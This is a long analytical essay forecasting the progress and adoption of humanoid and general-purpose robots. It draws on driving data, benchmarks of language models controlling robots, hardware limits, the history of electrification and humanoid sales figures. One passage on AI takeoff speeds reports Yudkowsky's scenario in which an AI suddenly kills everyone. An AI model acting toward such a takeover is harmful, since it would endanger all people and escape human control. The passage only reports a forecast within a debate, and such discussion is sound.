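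An average failure rate can hide the risk that many cars will need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so stationary cars blocked junctions. For example, if each car normally requests help three times an hour and each request takes a minute, one helper can serve at most 20 cars. If a power cut raises the rate to 30 requests an hour per car, the same helper can serve only two.

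Brooks expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change in the same way, as companies replace legs with wheels and five-fingered hands with grippers or suction cups but keep the name. Anyone forecasting that general-purpose robots will arrive by a certain year therefore needs to specify how much human help the robots may have.

### How far robots resemble cars

Driving is in some ways easier than housework. A self-driving car has to control its steering, power and brakes, while a humanoid has around 80 joints to control, by Brooks's estimate. The car also has to avoid touching anything except the road, whereas a robot doing housework has to handle objects. Roads have painted lines and shared rules, which kitchens lack.

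Data are also easier to collect for driving than for robotics. People drive anyway, and a car can record its camera footage and the driver's actions at almost no extra cost. Tesla drivers pay for the cars that do the recording, while a robotics company usually has to pay someone to operate a robot for every hour of demonstrations. If driving took this long with so much data available, general housework could take longer.

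The main reason for optimism is that most household mistakes do little harm, so people could trust a robot with the laundry before it had folded hundreds of millions of shirts. The robot can also stop in the middle of a job and wait for remote help without blocking a junction. Physical Intelligence's robot would have to cut its failures about 48-fold to get from its 52% success rate on Holson's tasks to 99%. That would take a little over nine years at the Tesla rate that METR measured, and between five and six at Roth's. Those figures assume that robot hands improve as fast as Tesla's driving system did. A robot that carries boiling water or lifts an elderly person would need to be far more reliable than 99%.

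## Whether advances in AI could make robots jump

Robots could improve suddenly without new motors or hands if the AI that controls them improved suddenly. This would require AI to advance abruptly or at an accelerating rate, its gains to carry over to robots, and robot bodies to be good enough already. Testing, building factories and any other necessary steps would also have to be fast enough not to hold robots back.

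### Two forecasts of AI progress

The researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI will advance abruptly. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate. AI Impacts notes that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses "slow takeoff" for a change lasting decades or centuries.

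Christiano thinks somebody will build a very powerful AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one. The first might raise economic growth to 50% a year, and he expects years to pass before another raises it to 100%. A slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to build, and companies have good reason to sell it as soon as it does anything useful. He has put the chance of a slow takeoff at about 70%.

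Yudkowsky expects no such warning. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. His best-known evidence is human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, but only humans build spacecraft. He argues that a modest change in a mind's design might therefore enormously increase what it can do. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting apes for engineering, whereas AI companies try to make every version useful.

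If robots follow Christiano's pattern, customers will see clumsy robots doing some jobs for years before robots can do most jobs. If Yudkowsky is right, people can learn little from this year's robots about what the best ones will be able to do soon afterwards.

Economic growth is an awkward measure of whether AI is improving gradually or suddenly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually and still hardly affect total output until just before it transforms the economy. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of the world's output, and its output triples every year while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 8% in the fourth year, 37% in the sixth and 129% in the eighth, although AI's growth rate never changes.

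AI could also speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* imagines a coding model that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, followed by models that do 2%, 5% or 50%, and finally one that does everything. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a computer program gains when only part of it runs faster. Automating 1% of the work speeds up research by about 1%, automating half of it doubles the speed, and going from 98% to 99% also doubles it. Automation could therefore proceed steadily for years with little visible effect and then quickly make AI research much faster. But by the same formula, any work that people or laboratory machines still have to do limits the gain.

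### AI's own record

AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found no jump of that size in AlexNet, the neural network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 16%. That was roughly three years earlier than expected at the previous rate, though only two earlier contests are available to estimate that rate. Still, AlexNet suggests that an advance can redirect a field without being a ten-year jump.

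Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year instead of eight. But a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate would have required about 80 extra points at once, and no model has come close to that.

Progress on a single test can look far more abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error. When the ARC Prize foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

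Nobody can express this gain in years, because the test had no history before March. Its designers also chose games that existing models were bad at, so the scores were bound to start low. The rise took more than one step, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30% in July. The software around the model also mattered a lot. Astra scored 99.9% with a version that preserved its reasoning between moves.

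Such rapid gains are common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI models now take only months to master tests meant to challenge them for years. But even some people at the leading companies describe overall progress as gradual. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once predicted that AI able to do most human work would arrive all at once. Fortune (2026) reports that he now thinks it has come "in bits and pieces".

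This record is better evidence of fast progress than of jumps, but fast progress in AI might be enough to make robot capabilities jump. METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons were doubling every two to six months in software and reasoning, and every 20 months for Tesla's driving system. If a robot suddenly gained two years of AI progress at one doubling every four months, its time horizon would double six times at once, which would take ten years at Tesla's rate. Whether this can happen depends on how robot makers use AI models.

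### How language models get into robots

In April 2022, Google researchers presented SayCan, a system that used a language model to help choose a robot's next step. The language model estimated how useful each of the robot's existing skills would be, and a second network estimated whether the robot could carry it out from its current position. The system multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product. If somebody spills a drink, "pick up a rag" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.2 for feasibility, because no rag is in reach. "Go to the kitchen" might score 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.12 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the kitchen first. The language model only helped choose among existing skills, and separate policies controlled the robot's movements.

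Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first vision-language-action model. Its developers used 130,000 robot demonstrations to teach it to output gripper positions much as it outputs words. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the largest version was so big, at 55 billion parameters, that it ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence's later π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

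Robot makers therefore use small models to control movement. The largest vision-language-action models in wide use have about 15 billion parameters, while outsiders estimate that Astra has trillions. When an AI company releases a much better large model, a robot maker can't just use it to control the motors. The robot maker has to wait for a better small model to train on robot data, or use the large one for tasks that don't need a quick response.

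Planning is the obvious candidate for a jump driven by AI. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, combines a model that reasons about the task with another that moves the robot. TechRound describes the newer Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 as a reasoning layer that sends instructions to lower-level systems. The humanoid maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this kind of reasoning, and Elon Musk has described his company's Grok model as the future coordinator of Tesla's Optimus robots, according to Epoch AI. A company that separates planning from movement in this way can install a better planner the day it is released.

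But planning was seldom the main obstacle. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that the hard part of making tea is picking up the teapot and filling it, not working out the order of the steps. For this reason he used to doubt that language models were much use to robots, but he now sees more value in them as a starting point for training robot policies.

Tests of AI models as robot programmers show the same divide. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui (2026) finds that general-purpose AI agents are good enough for tasks that mostly involve planning. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*, models succeed much less often when researchers take away ready-made commands such as "grasp the object and lift it" and leave them to program the grasp from individual movements.

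### What happened when language models took the controls

In a more detailed set of tests, Anthropic connected general AI models to simulated robots in several ways (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, *Claude plays robotics*, 2026). In one test, the models received camera images of a kitchen scene and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and chose each movement of a robot arm themselves. They completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. MolmoAct, a model trained specifically for robots, scored 86% on the same collection of tasks, according to Understanding Robots.

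The general models did far better when MolmoAct proposed each movement and they could accept or change it. But every combination still did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the general models changed correct movements. On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do, the best general models sometimes succeeded. So a better language model can help a robot most where the robot's own policy is weakest.

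Small changes in the connection also made a large difference. Berman and colleagues let the models place a cursor on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised the success rate of Claude Mythos Preview, the best performer, from 6% to 32%. A compass helped every model steer a four-legged robot. The models often failed because they lost track of where the robot was, and a second view of the room usually helped less than one number giving the robot's direction.

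Balancing was much harder. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Controlling legs in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced between 0.2 and 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model worked out its next move. The models would need to become 200 to 400 times faster, or about eight doublings, to keep up. Speed matters less for an arm fixed to a table, because it can stay still between commands.

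Anthropic hadn't set out to improve its models' robotics skills, and *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the gains to "much more general scaling". To give an idea of their size, *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (Backlist, 2026) reports that in another of the company's projects, Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from an older Claude model, though the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

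### Astra and the Golden Gate Bridge

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, two months after Anthropic's tests. Hindustan Times reports that Astra can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge if someone connects it to a robot arm, although OpenAI didn't design it for the physical world. The story comes from a post the week after the release by Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI. He gave Astra an arm, some brushes and a picture to copy, and published the result after five iterations. The arm cost about $150, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Astra planned where each stroke should begin and checked the painting through a camera as it worked.

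An employee of the company that sells the model gave this demonstration, and there is no record of how often it failed. Painting also doesn't require much precision, because a bridge with a stroke a few millimetres out of place still looks like a bridge. "Taught itself" is too strong, since Astra used the camera images to correct its plan and didn't retrain its network. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertises the model for computer use, software engineering and science, among other things, but not robotics. That doesn't prove the model was trained without robot data, and OpenAI hasn't published what the training data contained.

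Robocurve, an independent group that evaluates AI models on real robots, ran a better test. It had models control robot arms directly and counted their successes. The table combines figures from Understanding Robots, Huxiu and Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*.

| Task | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a block in a bowl | Claude Fable 5 | 5% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% (8 of 20) |
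| | GPT-6 Astra | 95% (19 of 20) |
| Fitting a round puzzle piece into its slot | GPT-6 Astra | 10% (2 of 20) |

Robocurve's co-founder Jay Chooi called Astra a "huge jump". Part of the rise could be a threshold effect. If the block task took ten independent moves, success rates of 5%, 40% and 95% would correspond to errors on 26%, 9% and 0.5% of the moves. Errors per move would still have fallen about seventeenfold from Fable 5.1 to Astra. But with only 20 attempts, Astra's true success rate could be as low as 75%, in which case errors per move would have fallen only threefold. Robocurve's record of earlier models is too short to show how many years of progress either reduction represents.

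The puzzle piece task is more informative about robots' usual problems. Astra chose the positions of the gripper, and an ordinary program calculated the joint angles needed to reach them. This works when an error of a centimetre doesn't matter. But fitting a piece into its slot takes small corrections in response to contact, and Astra failed at this nine times in ten.

RoboDojo, a collection of 42 simulated tasks from several universities, shows the same weakness. Astra briefly had the highest average, ahead of specialised models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well on tasks that take general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but badly on precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. Astra could have missed first place if the collection had included a few more tasks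 that require precision.

Researchers at Stanford and Caltech have built a household robot, HomeBody, around this division of labour. Astra chooses which of five skills to use, such as grasping or opening a drawer, and where to use it, while a gaming laptop calculates the arm's movements. The robot collected coffee bags and threw away spoiled milk in a kitchen from which it had no training data, Berliner Zeitung reports. It also searched its stored images for a person's tablets, opened the right drawer and handed them over. But the researchers have shown only two tasks in one laboratory kitchen. The robot stood still while it waited for Astra, and parts of the video were sped up 14-fold.

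By late November 2026, OpenAI had a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had nine models write programs to control a simulated Unitree humanoid, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Astra scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46 for the September version, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models got full marks for walking around a warehouse without knocking over packages. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The robots moved boxes onto shelves only by pressing them between their palms, without closing their fingers.

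Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that most researchers are nervous about treating ChatGPT as a sign of what robots will soon do, and he named dexterity as the biggest obstacle. The results with Astra support him on dexterity, but they also show that gains in planning can reach robots within days of a model's release, which few people expected from a model built for office work. Robots could therefore improve quite suddenly at jobs that require many decisions but little dexterity, such as fetching and tidying.

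Slowness may be easier to fix than clumsiness. Robocurve kept the same model, Astra, but changed the software between it and a pair of real robot arms so that Astra could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The task was to stand three bottles upright. According to Laurente-Ticong, successes rose from five in ten attempts to all ten, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost of the AI fell from $164 to $13 per attempt. Engineers have had only a few months to connect such models to robots, so they can probably find more ways to save time and money.

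### Whether the bodies are good enough

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that "if you're blaming [the hardware], you're making excuses". As evidence, he said that today's robots are incredibly capable when a person controls them remotely.

His MIT colleague Pulkit Agrawal thinks robots still have to master force. A policy that controls only position tells the hand where to go, whatever it meets on the way. Roboticists have known a better method for more than 40 years, which is to make the arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber were attached to it:

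$$F = K(x_{\text{target}} - x) - D\dot{x}$$

Here $F$ is the force the arm applies, $x_{\text{target}}$ is where the hand should be, $x$ is where it is and $\dot{x}$ is its speed. $K$ is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and $D$ sets how strongly the shock absorber resists movement. Suppose a robot is drawing on a whiteboard and its camera misjudges the distance, so the target lies two millimetres behind the surface. At a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the pen presses on the board with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-kilogram bag, and its tip is ruined. At 200 newtons per metre, it presses with 0.4 newtons. Scott Kuindersma explains that engineers make the spring soft in the direction of the board, and stiff along it to keep the lines accurate.

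An engineer has to know a lot about the robot and the task to choose those values, so the method is hard to apply in a new kitchen. A learned policy could choose them itself, but Kuindersma says that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals it would need. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind accepts that vision-language-action models mostly learn to move from one pose to another. She thinks some work would probably remain even with an internet-sized collection of such data.

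Robots can partly avoid the problem by moving slowly. A hand moving at a tenth of the speed hits an object with a hundredth of the energy. This is one reason Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves gracefully on an empty floor but very slowly when it picks up car parts. Moving slowly also makes each task cost more for a customer who pays for the robot by the hour.

Cameras are a better substitute for touch than many roboticists expected. Physical Intelligence's robots did Holson's tasks without force sensors, and Parada says her own group was surprised by how much a robot could do using position alone. According to Holson, a wrist camera can show both the robot's rubber fingers bending when they press on an object and the object giving way. The bending should be visible even if the object is as stiff as an egg. The camera won't help when the object hides the fingers, or when the robot has to react faster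 than its policy can process an image.

Tedrake and Agrawal disagree less than it seems. A remote operator who succeeds with a robot's own motors and sensors also has a lifetime's experience of how objects behave, which Agrawal says the policies lack. Most of the experts who spoke to Quanta Magazine expected progress to need both better AI and better hardware, including better touch sensors and hands that are strong but light and yielding. None of them thought robots would need a new material such as artificial muscle.

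Frank Park, who wrote a standard textbook on robotics, calls the design of today's vision-language-action models "just all wrong" and wants a new one in which a network learns force and acceleration from the start. Brooks likewise argues that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity, however many billions investors spend on training them. The models already do more than they could if their design were entirely wrong, but Park could be right that they will level off well short of general-purpose work. In that case, better language models would do little to improve robots' dexterity. A new design might then bring a sudden gain, because the motors, cameras and computers it needed would already be available.

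Teleoperation also can't show how long a robot's body lasts. HomeBody's finger motors overheated during longer use. Reflex, a robotics company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, Hindustan Times reports. A wire that bends once every two seconds for 16 hours a day would reach that number in under two years. Ludovic Righetti of New York University says robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a single grain of sand by touch.

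### Experiments that take time

A software company can test a new program thousands of times in an afternoon, but a physical trial, such as a robot picking up a glass, has to run in real time. By Amdahl's law, if half of a year-long robot project is programming and the other half is physical trials, an AI that programs instantly shortens the project to six months, and shortening it further requires faster trials.

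One way to test robots faster is to run many at once. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, its maker needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If each attempt takes five minutes, one robot needs 250 hours, while a hundred robots need 2.5 hours.

Nvidia's ENPIRE project put AI agents in charge of such trials. According to Ars Technica's *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*, the agents had a laboratory full of robot arms and a large computing budget. Rambler's *Роботы Nvidia научились сами устанавливать видеокарты в материнские платы* reports that eight agents had to solve each task as quickly as possible and without errors. They read articles online, shared their findings and tried new movements until one arm could hand a graphics card to another, which slotted it into a motherboard. The project is good evidence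 that AI can take over much of a robotics researcher's work. The agents found solutions faster when more robots worked at the same time, which suggests that the number of robots had limited their progress.

Better simulation would replace some of the physical trials. Huxiu reports that the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave Astra video and movement data from a real robot, and Astra worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene and estimated physical properties for a simulator. If such copies are accurate enough, robots could get years of simulated practice overnight. But Robocurve's founders warn in their Y Combinator profile that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse on real robots.

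Robots also encounter problems that nobody thought to simulate. Fauna Robotics had a robot that walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on an unusually rough carpet. Some of Agility Robotics' older machines shut down when they crouched, because a chip had gradually bent out of position. Using more robots would have revealed the carpet problem sooner. The chip fault appeared only after robots had been in use for some time, although engineers can speed up such ageing with heat, vibration and constant movement.

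### Robots that build robots

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought make the most ambitious case that none of this will hold robots back for long. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they consider a future in which AI can do all mental work. The AI first raises output by directing human workers, then runs factories in which robots build more robots and factories. They estimate that, even with current physical technology, the whole stock of machines could double about once a year.

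A yearly doubling wouldn't look like an explosion at first, since China's production of humanoids is already growing faster than that. But a small industry can buy its motors, metal and electricity from a much larger economy. The robots Davidson and Hadshar describe would have to keep doubling after they needed more than that economy could supply, so robots would also have to dig mines and build power stations. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion would take about 13 years at one doubling a year.

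The estimate also depends on removing people almost completely. If human workers still had to provide 5% of the labour for each robot, the same number of workers could supply at most 20 times as many robots as before. Chip factories take years to build, and governments may not allow companies to build power stations and mines that quickly. AI might get around some of these limits, for example by designing robots that need fewer scarce parts, but the new designs would also need testing. Davidson and Hadshar also start by assuming AI that can do all mental work and robots that can do skilled physical work, so they explain how robots could multiply after a breakthrough but give no reason to expect one.

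Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics company Pantograph, thinks that a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. He argues that once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous acts, the AI needed to chain them into complex tasks will already exist. The results with Astra make his claim about the AI plausible. But Astra lacked reliable dexterity when it failed to fit the puzzle piece 18 times out of 20, and Gajewski's forecast depends on the specialised models acquiring it soon. Assembly requires very high reliability. If putting a humanoid together took 1,000 operations and a robot got each one right 99.9% of the time, it would finish only 37% of its copies without a mistake.

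Assembling a robot is also a small part of making one. A robot that could assemble others would replace the people who bolt arms to torsos and plug in cables, but it would still have to wait for other factories to deliver the motors, bearings and chips.

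## From a working robot to robots in wide use

New York and London had power stations by 1881, according to History News Network, but by 1900 electricity had done little to make businesses more efficient. The economic historian Paul David compared this delay with the slow gains from computers. David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%. If motors spread along a logistic curve, they would have needed two more decades to reach 95%.

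The electric motors worked, and the delay came largely from factories built around steam power. One huge engine turned shafts and belts that drove every machine at the same speed, so factories stacked their machines on several floors around it. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. AcaWiki's *The dynamo and the computer*, a summary of David's paper, describes the resulting gains as minimal.

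Much larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* finds that electric power saved energy, but that the higher output from the same workers and equipment mattered more. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) dates the marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, almost four decades after the first power stations. Owners whose steam-powered factories still made money had good reason to wait, because the new layout often required a new building.

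Humanoid makers hope to avoid this delay. A machine the size and shape of a person could in principle take over a workstation without any rebuilding, just as a large electric motor could replace a steam engine. The comparison suggests the first gains might be small, since the shelves, aisles and pace of work would still suit people. But a robot that does a worker's job equally well saves a wage from the first day, whereas replacing a steam engine mainly saved energy.

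### Six decades of factory robots

In 1961 General Motors put the first industrial robot, a hydraulic arm called Unimate, to work in New Jersey lifting hot metal parts out of a casting machine. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, now counts about 5 million robots in factories worldwide, more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Most of the robots now working in factories therefore arrived more than half a century after Unimate.

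Factories installed 603,000 robots in 2025, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). They installed 542,000 in 2024, which the International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) describes as more than double the number ten years earlier. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is growth of about 7% a year after 2026.

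These numbers depend on customer demand as well as on what robots can do. In 2025 installations rose by 20% in China but fell by 19% in Japan and 14% in Europe, although robot makers sell much the same machines in all three. Rzeczpospolita links the fall in Germany to weak demand from carmakers. Robots can improve every year and still sell badly when their main customers aren't building new production lines.

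### Brooks's four time scales

In his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people forecast badly because they confuse four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | How long it takes | Brooks's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks: first model of a neuron in 1943, victory over older image-labelling methods in 2012 |
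| Hype | About a year in his example | AI agents: absent from advertisements on San Francisco buses in mid-2025, in nearly all the AI advertisements there a year later |
| Deployment, from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix: begun in 1969, followed by the free version Linux in 1991, which Microsoft adopted in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Home electrification, air travel, shipping containers |

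Brooks adds that a "gold rush" often follows the first solid demonstrations, with major variations on the same idea arriving every six months or so. Robot policies seem to be in such a phase. But the pace of new policies is a poor guide to how fast warehouses will add robots, because developing policies and deploying robots are different processes.

His evidence for the length of the deployment phase is weaker. His main hardware example is the self-driving car, which he first heard about in a talk in 1987. But he defines deployment as starting from a solidly engineered product, and the car of 1987 was a research vehicle. Waymo didn't open its driverless taxis to the general public until 2020, and most of the years in between were spent on research.

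Brooks also chose the cases himself, and some hardware has spread faster. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and about six years later most American adults owned a smartphone. Amazon bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva in 2012 and announced its millionth robot in 2025. Both had advantages that a household robot would lack. Smartphones used existing networks and replaced phones that people were already buying. Amazon owned the robot maker and could design its warehouses around the machines.

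A reader of the essay asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, so that ten years might now be enough. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made in all his examples. That is a reasonable warning against wishful thinking, but it doesn't show whether adoption has sped up.

### Who is buying humanoids

Estimates of humanoid sales vary widely. The research firm Omdia estimated shipments in 2025 at 13,000, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). The IFR counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). Its count excludes consumer and military humanoids but includes wheeled ones.

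Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts them at about 19,100. Both figures are far below the 40,000 that China's industry ministry says the country built in those months. Some of those robots may have been waiting for buyers, or the ministry may use a broader definition.

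The estimates also differ on who bought the robots. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of shipments went to entertainment, data production and research, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. By that estimate, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, while factories were on course to install over 300,000 ordinary industrial robots. TechNode reports that more than 70% went to "industrial and commercial applications". Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that perform on stage or greet customers in shops.

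A robot delivered to a factory may not do useful work there. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work, because research institutions had bought them or companies were using them to generate data for AI models. Carmakers, among the first customers, were running trials with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of robots in their plants.

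Customers who need to move goods often buy something simpler than a humanoid. IFR (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. The federation counted about 17 of these transport robots for every humanoid.

The Galbot robot that Understanding AI saw in a pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026 shows what a paying customer can get. At 40 seconds a box, it would move 90 boxes an hour. Galbot told Understanding AI that its newer installations are twice as fast, which would mean 180 an hour. But if the warehouse added ten products a week and a technician needed two hours to train the robot on each, the training would take up half of a full-time job, however fast the robot moved.

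### Cheaper robots or smaller ones

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025. Under Wright's law, if the price falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, a drop that large would take 5.7 doublings, or roughly a fiftyfold increase in cumulative production.

Production grew much more than that. Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. By the end of 2025 it had sold 5,632, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). That is over a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If each doubling had cut the price by 20%, the price would have fallen by 90%. It fell by 72%, or about 12% per doubling. This rate depends heavily on the small starting number. If Unitree had already built 50 humanoids by the end of 2023, counting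 prototypes, the rate would be 17%.

But Wright's law is about cost, and a company can lower its prices by accepting less profit. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, gives Unitree's gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after the cost of making them. 张 (2026), in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, gives the revenue from humanoids. Together with the sales figures, they allow a rough estimate of the cost per robot:

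| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Implied cost per robot (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 88% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | about 261,000 | 69% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | about 5,200 | 166,400 | 63% | 61,000 |

Unitree's average price fell by 427,000 yuan, but the cost of making a robot fell by only about 12,000, so nearly all of the price cut came out of the company's gross profit per robot. Prices can't keep falling this way for long. Selling at cost would reduce the 2025 price by 63% and leave nothing to pay for research, and any further cuts would have to come from lower costs.

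Even the 16% fall in cost may come partly from selling smaller robots, rather than from learning to build the same robot more cheaply. In 2023 Unitree sold only the full-size H1. In May 2024 it introduced the medium-sized G1, which is cheaper to buy and to make, and later the compact R1. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026) lists starting prices of 85,000 yuan for the G1 and 29,900 for the R1 Air.

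A shift to smaller models could explain the whole fall in the average price. If 16% of the robots sold in 2025 had been H1s at the 2023 price and the rest G1s at 85,000 yuan, the average would have been 166,400 yuan without a price cut on any model. The real mix was different, and many G1s sold for more than the starting price, so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. Unitree's finance chief, Wang Feng, says the company has continued to reduce its production and purchasing costs. The cost of one unchanged model over several years would be a much better test of Wright's law. A university that wants a small robot for research benefits much more from the lower average price than a factory that needs a full-size one.

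### How much faster robots could spread

Robots will probably spread more slowly than ChatGPT, the usual example of fast adoption, because somebody has to build each one. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A new user needed only a browser and a device they already owned, so OpenAI could add people as fast as it could add computing capacity. Counterpoint Research expects humanoid shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. If shipments started at 50,000 that year and doubled annually, total shipments would reach 100 million by about the end of 2036. If they tripled annually, the total would reach 100 million by 2033. Bank of America forecasts 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, which is slightly less than doubling each year.

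Robots may be easier to build than earlier machines were. Even Brooks accepts this, and he calls the present "a golden age for robotics deployments" in his conference slides, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are not Sufficient* (2025). Robot makers can buy cheap cameras and motion sensors mass-produced for smartphones, and cheap, powerful motors and batteries mass-produced for electric scooters. Dexterous hands have no such mass market yet.

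The IFR lists labour shortages among the causes of growing demand for robots, but they can have only a modest effect on how quickly a robot pays for itself. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 to buy and install and does half the work of an employee who costs $50,000 a year. Ignoring upkeep, it pays for itself in four years. If a shortage raises the employee's cost by 20%, the payback time falls to three years and four months. If instead the robot becomes as productive as the employee, it falls to two years. Japan has one of the world's oldest populations, yet its factories installed fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024.

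The comparison between robots and ChatGPT holds best for software updates. If one warehouse robot learns to pick up a new kind of box, its maker can send that skill to every robot with the same hands and cameras, so a large fleet could become more useful overnight. However, most of the humanoids shipped so far went to entertainment, data collection or research, and an update can't make a small G1 tall enough to reach a high shelf. A faulty update can also reach every robot at once, so a careful operator would test each update on a few machines first.

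Even a capable robot has to meet a factory's ordinary requirements. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* lists working speed, energy use, maintenance costs, safety and durability. A customer can measure a robot's speed in an afternoon but needs much longer to find out whether its hands will last through three years of shifts. Insurers have a similar problem, because they normally base premiums on past claims and a new kind of robot has none.

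Renting out robots could bring them into wide use sooner, since customers can return a machine that doesn't work. Counterpoint Research says rental has made it easier for businesses to adopt AgiBot's humanoids. But the maker or rental company has to pay for the robots up front and keep them running.

Repairs also limit how fast a fleet can grow, because someone has to train the technicians. Suppose a technician can visit and fix two robots a day, or about 40 a month. If each robot breaks down once a month, a million robots need 25,000 technicians. If each breaks down once a year, they need about 2,100.

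## What the patterns imply for forecasts

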